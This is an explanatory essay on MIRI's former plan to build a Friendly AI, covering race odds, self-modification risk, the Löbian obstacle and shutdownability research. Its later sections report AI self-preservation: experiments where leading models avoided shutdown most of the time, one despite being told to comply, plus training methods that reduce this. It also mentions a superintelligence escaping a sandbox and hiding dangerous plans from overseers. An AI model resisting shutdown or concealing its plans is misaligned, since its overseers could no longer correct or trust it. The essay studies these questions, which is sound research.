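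A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the Institute stood to lose by waiting for the theory. Suppose that ten other teams are trying to build the critical AI, that their chance of success is the same every year, and that the first success comes after 30 years on average. The Institute's theory also takes 30 years, and it starts building only then. The chance that nobody has finished by that point is *e*^(−30/30), or about 37 per cent. If the Institute then works as fast as one typical rival, it wins one in eleven of the races that are still open, for an overall chance of about 3 per cent. If the theory makes it ten times as fast, it wins half of those races, for an overall chance of 18 per cent. Even if it could build the AI on the day the theory was ready, it would lose 63 per cent of the time, so building quickly cannot make up for a theory that arrives late.

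Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, defended the plan by arguing that if a careless AI would be a catastrophe, winning without the theory of Friendliness only brings the catastrophe sooner. On this view, a 3 per cent chance of building a Friendly AI first is better than an excellent chance of building an unfriendly one first. That is a sound reason not to cut corners if careless AI really is that dangerous. Carl Shulman, who later helped to develop the race model, allowed that a team may sometimes have reason to cut precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but he warned that people use this argument in a biased way.

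Nesov did not show that the Institute was likely to win. He also left out a third possibility, which a later commenter raised. If the Institute finished the theory while another team was finishing the AI, the two groups might be able to combine their work. The Institute could then lose the race and still shape the result if the other team adopted its theory.

### Would the theory have given the Institute a lead?

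If Friendly AI problems are AI problems, a finished theory might be a large part of a finished design, and the Institute could win back some of the time it had spent. People at the Institute apparently believed this. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), report hearing that its design would have a "decisive implementation advantage". By their account, the reasoning was that nobody can add safety to an AI afterwards, so research on Friendliness has to settle basic questions about the AI's architecture. Any general AI has to settle the same questions, so the answers would save work later. Everyone else, on this view, was relying on misguided principles and would succeed only when hardware was powerful enough for something close to brute force.

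Fox and Sotala agreed that the Institute led on Friendliness but saw no reason to expect it to lead on implementation. Systems such as OpenCog are large and messy and use any technique that seems to help, including ones that might interact in unexpected ways. A team that is free to work this way has a decisive lead over one that insists on a pure theory.

They also thought that most of the work of building an AI would remain after the theory was complete. They compared the theory to AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI's developers hoped to scale it down into something that could run, but had produced only toy systems. A working AI based on the Institute's theory would likewise need shortcuts and compromises, and would no longer be what the theory described.

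At least one commenter answered, correctly for 2013, that neither approach had come anywhere near a self-improving AI, so nobody had much evidence about which was faster. But MIRI's side of the October 2013 discussion leaned toward the same view as Fox and Sotala. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, a speaker, apparently Muehlhauser, says that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower AI algorithms, and that someone who cared about safety from the beginning would choose a very different architecture. If he was right, a team with the theory would take the slower route.

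Fox and Sotala mention a further difficulty only in passing. If the theory saves effort, it saves the same effort for any other builder who obtains it. The Institute could keep its advantage only by keeping the theory secret, but a secret theory could not make anyone else's AI safer. The larger the implementation advantage was, the more the plan to build the AI conflicted with the hope that the critical project would adopt the theory if the Institute lost.

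Asked why anyone should expect the Institute's design to be ahead of the others, someone at the Institute replied, "We shouldn't. It probably won't. We can try, though." The writer was apparently Muehlhauser, who expressed the same doubts elsewhere. He also wanted to influence the people who would lead the field 10 to 40 years later, and noted that Yudkowsky might see the matter differently. He thought the Institute should decide about secrecy case by case.

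Fox and Sotala accepted that the theory could be the right thing for the Institute to work on, even with little hope of finishing first, if a very fast takeoff was certain to follow the first general AI. They doubted that anyone could be certain of this, and urged work on imperfect safety measures for other people's AIs alongside the theory. Yudkowsky considered that work hopeless.

### "As necessary"

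The disagreement over who should build the AI extended to MIRI's leaders. When MIRI updated its bylaws in early 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had to agree on a mission statement. Muehlhauser called the wording a compromise in a post on the MIRI website that June. The statement committed MIRI to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI would do relevant research, raise awareness, advise researchers and leaders, and "as necessary" implement such an intelligence itself "with humane, stable goals".

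Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating the Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that this was best and hoped it would never be necessary. He also raised the question of whether MIRI could do it, since few people thought a non-profit research organisation had much chance of being first. Muehlhauser could read the quoted clause as describing a last resort, while Yudkowsky could read it as the plan. The clause didn't specify who would decide when MIRI should start building, or how MIRI would catch up if it had left the building to others until then.

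The compromise made little difference to the daily work, because both men wanted MIRI to do the mathematics right away. Muehlhauser thought somebody had to start early, whoever eventually built the AI, because powerful people might not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to finish the theory in time. The philosopher Nick Beckstead helped him set out the wider case as a series of premises. One was that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make the development of machine intelligence go better. Muehlhauser thought this premise was the most dubious and the least examined.

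A participant in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, an online discussion from the same year, gave a different argument against the premise. If a small group could solve every relevant problem within a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably do it in a fraction of the time once it took the problem seriously. The participant also argued that if 10 to 50 people could make AI safe and build it in less than 50 years, a few hundred slightly superhuman AIs running 1,200 times faster than people should be able to do the same work in less than a month. Both arguments imply that MIRI in particular becomes less necessary as the problem gets easier for it to solve.

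Muehlhauser's worry about timing is a partial answer. The wider field might start on the safety problem too late, and AIs might not be safe to put to work on it until they had already solved it. But these are reasons to prepare the theory for others or get them to start sooner, not evidence that a small non-profit could win.

### Should the Institute have wanted to win?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued with Yudkowsky about the plan for two decades. In 2004 he suggested that the Institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity, such as increasing human intelligence. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he argued from people's past record with philosophical problems that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to all the problems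 its AI would depend on.

Looking back on the old plan in 2025, Dai argued that it was bad even on what people knew at the time, and even if making AI safe had turned out to be technically easy. He had five objections:

1. MIRI was relying on its own theory of what morality is. Putting new or controversial philosophy into an AI is a bad idea even if the engineering works.
2. Some safety problems are "illegible", meaning that people have trouble seeing or understanding them, and a small team could not be sure of finding them all.
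3. If the plan had worked, a small group would at some point have held the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group with this if they had known about it.
5. The plan predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

The second objection leads to a dilemma if MIRI finishes its AI and has to decide whether to switch it on. According to Dai, a small team could never justify enough confidence to do so. A cautious team would therefore not launch, which would make building the AI pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

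Dai argued that even very careful checking by the team might not catch its mistakes, and he gave an example from cryptography, his own field. Cryptographers have published security proofs that the whole research community could examine and had every incentive to find flaws in, yet some of the systems turned out to be insecure years later because a proof relied on a wrong assumption. Cryptography is also simpler and much better understood than AI. Dai would have been more comfortable with scrutiny by thousands of first-rate researchers over years or decades, but MIRI could not have allowed that because it needed speed and secrecy.

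A participant who had spent years working towards a later version of MIRI's plan thought this went too far. They argued that experts can know that a system is secure in certain senses, even though many amateurs are wrongly sure that theirs are. Given what was at stake, the participant would have wanted the plan to go ahead if there had been a real solution, repeated checks and a sane way of making the decision.

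Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended MIRI on its record. He recalled that in about 2011 Carl Shulman had predicted that a small Friendly AI team would adopt very high standards of proof and drop any design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thought this was roughly what happened. MIRI did several years of confidential research, possibly in an attempt to build an AI, concluded that it would not work and changed course. This is reassuring about recklessness, but it doesn't fully answer Dai, because MIRI never had to give up a design that seemed finished, which is harder than giving up one that is plainly failing. Dai considered it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short of working.

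Habryka also doubted that building the AI had been MIRI's primary plan. In his experience of the previous ten years, its researchers had mostly tried to make technical progress, build a research field, and help the people who would make the big decisions think more clearly. Jessica Taylor, who took part in discussions at MIRI, recalled talk of using a more limited AI to transform the strategic situation, but said it was unclear how far MIRI meant to build one itself. Dai replied that he was criticising the older plan. The evidence for that period supports Dai. According to the tax filings, Emerson's bulletin and Yudkowsky's video, the Institute existed to build a Friendly AI. After 2013, staff may well have had different views of whether MIRI planned to build the AI itself.

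Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest reply to the five objections, and described it as three parts honest opinion to one part devil's advocacy. He accepted the first four as serious problems but thought they would apply to whoever built the AI. An international project would also use its own theory of morality, miss hidden problems, and put a few people in a position to take power. It would probably expose the world to a risk most people did not want, and if it waited for the world's consent, someone else would build the AI first. As Byrnes understood it, the case for the plan had always been that it was very bad and every other plan was worse, so to refute it Dai needed to show that another plan was better, not just list its faults.

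Dai proposed instead to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, through cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes thought this would only speed everything up, because the geniuses alive today have done more to advance unsafe AI than to make AI safe. Yudkowsky had written, in a paper that Habryka quoted, that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might "switch jobs" if someone found a better way.

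Byrnes's reply is strongest if someone will build the AI soon whatever MIRI does. The less likely this is, the more Dai's third and fourth objections count, because a small group that takes a risk on everyone's behalf can no longer argue that someone else would have taken it anyway. Yudkowsky had not expected to ask permission. In the January 2000 plan, he wrote that supporters should be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and he considered moving the open-source project to Australia or even China. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought it might be right to build the AI first if someone was going to build it anyway and there was a way to make it safe. Dai objected that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, so too many groups would decide that they should build it first.

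On the fifth objection, Byrnes distinguished building an AI from telling people how important AI would be. Legg first learned of the idea of general AI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could have given the talk and had those contacts without any plan to build an AI. Byrnes also doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever worried about the Institute getting there first. This fits what Legg told Yudkowsky in 2008, that the Institute was unlikely to be first and therefore unlikely to matter. The Institute did help bring DeepMind into existence as a competitor, though DeepMind's founders do not seem to have seen the Institute as a rival.

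Yudkowsky has since come out against racing altogether. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, a page called *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* says that it does not matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence. An AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". This fits the rule he adopted in late 2002 better than it may seem, because the Institute never claimed that good intentions were enough and meant to start building only once it had the theory. The page rejects racing because nobody has anything like a full understanding of how these systems work inside.

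## Could the theory be added to a project that was not built around it?

If someone else was likely to build the critical AI first, the Singularity Institute's theory could still have mattered if the builders used it in their system. The theorists' task would then depend on how late the builders could adopt it. If they could add it to a nearly finished AI, the theorists could wait to see which project was ahead before handing it over. But if the theory had to shape the design from the first day, they would have to persuade the right project years before anyone knew which one would build the critical AI.

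Yudkowsky thought the theory had to shape the design, so he had little hope of helping "a random AGI project" and wanted one that had shared MIRI's concern from the start. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 discussion, he considered the alternative of a technique that would turn a powerful AI of any design into a Friendly one. He did not know what such a technique would be, so he was not counting on it. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose engineers choose the architecture to suit the guarantees they need.

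### What a Friendly AI could borrow

Amodei asked at what level safety had to begin in an AI system. Engineers might assemble an AI from 80 modules, like Lego bricks, and he did not see why the lowest ones had to take account of the system's overall goals. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system in a Friendly AI if Google sold one that had learned statistically from data and could fly a plane or guide a robot.

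He was mostly happy to, provided that the programmers understood the learning algorithm and the module did not choose actions. He would have worried about a black box of evolving programs that nobody understood, but he agreed that hardly any modern AI was like that. He would also accept almost any program that searches for proofs, because a proof's validity does not depend on how the program found it. The exception is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox.

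He had much less trust in parts that choose actions. His example was a system that varies its policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. He thought even this was basically fine for ordinary tasks with the computing power of 2013. If such a policy also controlled how the AI changed its own code, he guessed that another 50 years of research might get something useful out of it, but he said "it scares me".

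The difference arises because failed predictions can reveal an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. If an AI believes things fall upwards, its predictions will soon fail, and its healthy parts can notice. If a faulty change alters a tenth of what the AI wants, no prediction fails as a result, and the rest of the AI has no obvious way to detect the fault. A borrowed vision module can therefore be wrong without doing lasting harm, but a borrowed decision-maker can change the goals of the whole AI.

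A Friendly design leaves its builders free to use any means in certain places, so pieces of someone else's AI might fit there. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about starting with an AI built by any means and trying to put a Friendly architecture on top. A project that adopted the theory late might keep its perception and proof search, but it would have to rebuild the part that decides what to do, which is a lot to ask of the leading project in the last months of a race.

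His division also assumes that an AI can be separated into modules, but present-day language models cannot be separated as cleanly. When a company uses one as an agent, the same learned weights hold what it knows and choose what it does. By his 2013 standard, the whole model is a part that chooses actions, and he would have been most concerned about a model that also rewrites its own code or trains its successor.

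### A billion changes

Self-modification worried Yudkowsky most because the risks add up. In a comment under Fox and Sotala's essay, he imagined an AI that changes itself a billion times. If each change carries an independent risk *p* of losing the AI's goals, the earlier formula, (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the chance that they survive *n* changes.

| Chance of corruption per change | Goals survive a million changes | Goals survive a billion changes |
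|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 37% | Practically never (about 1 in 10^434) |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in ten billion | 99.99% | 90% |

Yudkowsky wrote that any independent risk of failure at each change adds up to a probability of about 1 over a billion changes, leaving the builder "100% doomed". The last row shows that this is an overstatement, because the odds remain good if the risk per change is small enough. But nobody knew how to establish a risk of one in ten billion for a loose collection of heuristics. His alternative was still a proof-like core that adds no separate risk at each change. He thought this was possible because an AI's first changes to itself happen on a computer chip, which is a predictable environment.

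The result is very different if the failures are not independent. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a design's way of checking changes is sound, and a 60 per cent chance that it has a flaw and lets a bad change through every thousand changes. The risk at the first change is then 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times worse than the top row of the table. Yet the chance of surviving a billion changes is 40 per cent, because a sound design survives all of them. The builder takes one large risk, in choosing the design. Yudkowsky would presumably have answered that every heuristic design is flawed in this way and that only something like a proof would give a builder a sound one. He may have been right, but the arithmetic cannot show which designs work.

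A builder can also make the risk shrink from one change to the next. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and gives each test a smaller allowance for error than the one before. If the total allowance is δ, the *k*th test gets δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)). With δ at 10 per cent, the first test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a change, the second 1.7 per cent, and the thousandth about one in ten million. Because the allowances never add up to more than δ, the chance of ever approving a change that is no improvement stays below 10 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

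Surprisingly little extra evidence is needed. Suppose each proposed change raises the AI's average score by one percentage point, and the builders want a 90 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 210,000 test cases are enough for the first change and about 1.3 million for the billionth. Without such a rule, errors accumulate much as Yudkowsky feared. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a policy of adopting whatever looked good on a quick screening made at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs, each only 40 rounds long.

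This answers the claim that only proof can stop the risks from accumulating, but not Yudkowsky's other doubt about testing. The test shows that an average score went up on a chosen set of tasks. Yudkowsky said that 10,000 trials in simulation and one later trial in the real world are not drawn from the same distribution. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to cover the world with smiling faces, it no longer needs the people. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such a brittle goal would be badly dysfunctional long before that. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have achieved its goal perfectly well all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the goal.

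### Who checks the checker

Wu and colleagues also require that the AI be unable to change the evaluator, the test data or the error accounts, so their guarantee covers an AI that improves everything except these.

Yudkowsky wanted the judge included, which raises a difficulty for proof as well. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff studied what they called tiling agents, which approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a consistent mathematical system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. The system therefore cannot prove this for every P, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

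*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that is about to rewrite itself. The machine would need to establish that whatever its new version proves will be true, but it cannot establish even that its present version reasons soundly. One solution is to forbid it to rewrite certain parts of its code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proposes a related restriction. When a system evaluates its own changes, its score can diverge from its real objective in a way that improving the score does not correct, so the paper proposes limiting how much the system evaluates and how many changes it can propose.

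If some part of the AI has to stay fixed anyway, perhaps builders could attach a fixed part to an existing AI. Steinhardt proposed something like this in 2013. He described a program that runs any algorithm but stops whenever a particular input becomes one. Yudkowsky said that this was a property of the machine the mind was running on, and that the mind would build another machine without that property as soon as it could. A fixed part therefore constrains only an AI that has no reason to get rid of it. Whether the AI has such a reason depends on its goals, which he thought nobody could add late.

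### Ten per cent against sixteen

Fox and Sotala expected someone else to build the first critical AI, with a messier design, so they thought complete safety was the wrong standard. They compared a theory that has a 10 per cent chance of delivering full safety with a rougher method that has a 40 per cent chance of delivering 40 per cent safety. The expected safety is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for the theory and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the rougher method.

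Yudkowsky rejected the second figure. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought had a 40 per cent chance of working and that he was sure had none. The comparison depends on that figure. If the rougher method still has a 40 per cent chance of working as promised, it beats the theory as long as it makes an AI more than 25 per cent safe. If it makes an AI almost 0 per cent safe, as he believed, the theory's 10 per cent chance of making the AI fully safe is much better.

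Yudkowsky added that people who are content with a 40 per cent solution never think the problem through far enough to discover that their real chance is near zero. This is a fair warning about how people in a field can fool themselves, but it doesn't show that any particular method fails. His evidence was mostly his experience of other people's proposals, and Steinhardt complained in October 2013 that he seemed to judge people's ability in this area by whether they agreed with things he considered settled.

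Fox and Sotala also thought it was generous to assume that the theory would make an AI 100 per cent safe. The proof might contain a mistake, and even if it did not, the working AI would depart from the theory. If a finished theory made the real system only 50 per cent safe, the theory's value would fall to 0.05, and the rougher method would need to be only 12.5 per cent safe to match it. A cryptography research assistant who largely sided with Yudkowsky in the discussion recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it.

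Another commenter proposed several layers of defence in case a proof was wrong. Layers give more protection when they fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail half the time will fail together one time in eight if their failures are unrelated, but half the time if one weakness defeats them all. A third participant was virtually certain that a superhuman AI would find a weakness shared by all the layers. The commenter who had proposed them replied that this ascribed magical powers to the AI. Yudkowsky accepted that safeguards could be useful as alarms, if the builders abandoned the whole approach when one went off. He expected careless builders to fix the symptom, announce that the AI was back on track and carry on.

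He said he would change his mind if some exactly right method turned out to be so easy that builders could add it to a system not designed for it, which he thought would be like getting Google Maps to play chess with its route-finding algorithm. He advised anyone who hoped for this to pick a subproblem and solve it in a way they could know was correct. He suspected they would soon find that making a plug-in solution was harder than building the surrounding AI themselves.

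### A sliding scale

According to Steinhardt, the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a project they can add it. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach.

In the five-project example, theorists whose method fits any finished system have to persuade only the winner, at a time when the danger is easier to see. If their method requires a new architecture, they have to persuade every plausible winner at the start. Theorists can therefore reduce the persuasion they need by doing more research. MIRI had more confidence in its research than in its powers of persuasion, yet it was working on the kind of method that needed more persuasion, because Yudkowsky did not believe that a method that fits any finished system existed. Methods that anyone could pick up would also have had a drawback, since Muehlhauser worried that knowledge of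 how to build a Friendly AI would help people build unsafe ones.

Amodei doubted that the early parts of an AI needed so much care. He thought an AI with an opaque vision module could perhaps learn the module's limitations. He also suspected that safety and competence go together, so many AIs that might have ended the world would first fail through some basic mistake. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but he thought an AI could work without being safe.

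Yudkowsky and Amodei came closest to agreeing about what would settle the matter. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see what an AI was thinking more easily than he supposed. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. He thought builders could have an AI display its plans and stop following it if they disliked what they saw. Yudkowsky feared that the display would be pages of explanation nobody could understand, with a dangerous component hidden under a dull name such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

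### Better tools first

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected to the timing of the research. He imagined that the Institute had finished a Friendly AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has been able to test them and learn from the results.

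Karnofsky wanted people to first build an AI that works as a tool, like the Google Maps-style system he had described to Tallinn. It would show a person the best action instead of taking it, and he thought its help could make any earlier theory of Friendliness "moot". In the October 2013 discussion he accepted that somebody would have to solve the hard philosophical problems, but he thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". He thought the odds of success without the tool were basically zero.

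Karnofsky also saw an obstacle to adoption that even a perfect theory would not remove. A programmer who rushes to gain power by releasing an AI to act on its own is already ignoring ordinary caution. The theory would slow that programmer down just as ordinary testing would, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect them to use it. He thought cautious programmers would run their AI as a tool first and would then no longer need the early theory. If he was right on both points, hardly any project would both need the theory and use it.

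In MIRI's agreed summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky answered that development might go faster than anyone liked, and that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them. He also thought it was unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe. He thought a system that answers questions without having goals was possible in principle but would take about 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

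His reply depends heavily on a sudden takeoff. If capable AIs exist for years before any of them is overwhelmingly powerful, people can experiment on the earlier ones, as Karnofsky wanted. To some extent this is now possible, and researchers have begun doing it in the past two years.

### What has reached trained networks

From the mid-2010s, MIRI called its mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents "agent foundations". Abram Demski works on the part of it known as tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 appeal for help, he called the tiling results "very theoretical" and thought they were a long way from giving developers any advice that was not obvious. He knew of nobody else who was still working on tiling. Some of the results rely on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can predict the output of any computation, including their own, and that nobody can build.

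Demski had also lost interest in the Löbian approach and preferred results about probabilities. This was a limited setback for the 2013 work, because Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle for being precise enough for other people to start working on. He had told Steinhardt that it might never arise in a real AI.

A commenter on Demski's appeal asked whether the theory fits today's systems. Deep learning produces networks whose inner algorithm nobody knows, but the learning procedure stays fixed, so the commenter hoped that people could prove useful things about that procedure without a theory of complete self-rewriting. Demski was more pessimistic. He replied that if you do not know the algorithm, you cannot rule out that the network contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The theory would then still matter for a trained network, but developers could not check whether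 the network met the theory's conditions.

Other theorists start from the network instead. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a network as a combination of smaller agents, each with its own probabilities, and works out when combining them can leave every agent better off. This is impossible with only two outcomes, but possible with three or more if the network multiplies the agents' probabilities together in the right way instead of averaging them. These are theorems about a model of a network, and a developer could not yet use them to build a safer network.

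Statistical testing has got slightly further. Wu and colleagues tried their procedure on an image-recognition network, where it approved one change and rejected the next. This shows the procedure runs, but two changes are very few compared with a billion.

The idea that has spread most widely began in October 2013, when Yudkowsky asked for a design for a goal-directed AI that would not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, even though shutting down would prevent it from achieving its goal. Nate Soares and colleagues published a broader version of the problem in 2015. They wanted an AI that would accept correction, would not deceive its programmers, and would preserve their ability to correct it as it developed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, traces the later literature back to that paper.

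The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked on a narrower version, in which the AI shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024, Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it expects to do better by staying on. To avoid this, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training an AI to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that it has nothing to gain by delaying shutdown. The AI would still prefer better results to worse ones among runs of the same length.

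Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, turned this into a training method. Their reward penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while doing as well as it can within whichever length it gets. They used it on small simulated agents and on two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the language models in a new situation where the models could pay to influence when shutdown came. They report that training roughly halved the average probability of doing so. Qwen's dropped to 0.30 from 0.62, and Llama's to 0.23 from 0.42. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards.

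This is the best evidence against Yudkowsky's view that safety has to come first. Nobody designed Qwen or Llama around Thornley's theorem, and Cullen and colleagues added the property afterwards. But the evidence is limited because the models are small, still tried to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time, and could not rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky worried most about AIs that could. MIRI also supplied only the question, since the training method does not draw on the mathematics of tiling.

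Simpler methods work too. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

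Thorstad argues that results like these do not show that an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He also argues that the technical solutions carry a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. Cullen and colleagues found little sign of this, since their language models scored close to the maximum for usefulness, but they measured usefulness on their own small tasks. A company with a frontier model would have to weigh an unknown loss of performance against adding a sentence to the prompt, which usually works without any such loss. Yudkowsky would answer that this record covers only the situations in which people have tried it.

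## How were publication and personal influence meant to shape the leading projects, and did they?

If a project has to use the theory from the start, as Yudkowsky believed, anyone who wants to influence the critical project has to do it years before they know which project that is. One way round this is to influence the whole field of AI, so that any future leader will employ people who already know the theory. The Institute's plans from 2011 to 2016 add up to something like this chain:

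1. The Institute states open problems clearly enough for outsiders to work on them.
2. Able mathematicians and AI researchers take the problems up.
3. Their results win the respect of the AI field.
4. When the critical AI is near, people who know and trust the results work in the critical project or have its leaders' ear.
5. The results apply to the kind of AI that the project is building.
6. The project accepts the safety cost.

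If each of the six steps has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. If one step instead has only a 10 per cent chance, the total falls below 2 per cent, and work on the other five cannot raise it above 10 per cent. The Institute worked mostly on the first two steps.

### From recruitment to mathematics

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) was largely about finding people. Staff would visit universities, get to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and look for talent at the Mathematical Olympiad and at programming contests. The Singularity Summit, an annual conference, drew about 1,000 people, and LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month. The Institute expected published research to make it more credible, which would help it raise money and work with better researchers. The plan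 had no step for getting a finished result into somebody else's AI.

Two years later MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had handed over the Summit and its rationality training to other organisations. It also thought that research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which were increasing their own outreach, had a prestige it could not match.

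MIRI chose mathematics partly because it was a better way to reach academics. Some problems in Friendly AI, such as how to extrapolate human values, were too confusing for anyone to state precisely, but others, such as the Löbian obstacle, were already mathematical. A mathematician with the right background can understand such a problem quickly and enjoy working on it without believing that AI is dangerous, whereas readers of strategy research first have to accept several controversial assumptions. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog.

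MIRI held its first research workshop in November 2012, with four participants. One result was a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. The workshop's logic assigns probabilities to statements instead, and the system can describe those probabilities almost exactly. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who developed the idea further, suggested that Tarski's limit comes from demanding infinite precision. MIRI planned more workshops of four to eight participants, at about $5,000 per workshop, and preferred them to hiring because they were a cheap way to learn what produced results.

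The advantage of mathematics at step 2 was a disadvantage at step 4, because someone who works on the Löbian obstacle as a puzzle, with no opinion about AI risk, has no particular reason to join an AI company or to argue there for a more expensive design. The people who did come to care about AI risk had often arrived another way. When someone at MIRI asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found the organisation, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online.

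### Mathematicians or AI researchers

In the October 2013 discussion, whose transcript is on Open Philanthropy's website, Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Karnofsky had the impression that MIRI was pursuing whichever academics would pay attention, and he wanted it to spend more time with Steinhardt and other people who worked on AI. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics. AI projects also recruit from machine learning, so a machine learning researcher persuaded to take the problem seriously was more likely than a logician to end up working on a leading project.

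Muehlhauser was puzzled by the disagreement, because he saw engaging academia as a large part of his job. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had just given a lecture at MIT, but his account of the visit explains some of his pessimism. He had talked to a researcher whose work might bear on self-modifying AI, and the conversation soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay the same. He encountered the attitude that we should build our children and let them go their own way.

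Yudkowsky also complained that people who invented ideas for Friendly AI did not attack them, as cryptographers attack their own codes. Steinhardt replied that his adviser told him off for not attacking his own ideas, so at least some academics had the habit. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, and whether that was a serious field was part of the dispute. Karnofsky's explanation was that academics rarely choose problems by importance. He expected that if they came to work on Friendly AI for any reason, they would become as self-critical about it as people in established fields are.

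Yudkowsky had another doubt about turning the subject into an academic field. He said he would be more enthusiastic if he could picture a world where everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an unsafe one five years earlier. He believed that most of the work on Friendly AI is work on building AI. If so, a large public field would publish most of what a careless project needed.

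The participants also disagreed about how much MIRI had to do before other people could help. Steinhardt and Amodei thought describing a problem in English was enough, because academics are trained to turn a problem they understand into mathematics. In MIRI's summary of the discussion, Yudkowsky called people who could do this "miracles" and did not intend to rely on them. He expected that MIRI would have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before giving it to anyone else.

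If Yudkowsky was right, publication could add very little research. If MIRI has to do 80 per cent of the work on each problem, outside help lets it finish 1.25 problems with the effort of solving one alone. If it has to do half, it can finish two. If a written description makes up only 5 per cent of the work, as Amodei's view might suggest, MIRI can start twenty with the same effort. A small organisation that hopes to create a field therefore needs Amodei to be right, or nearly right.

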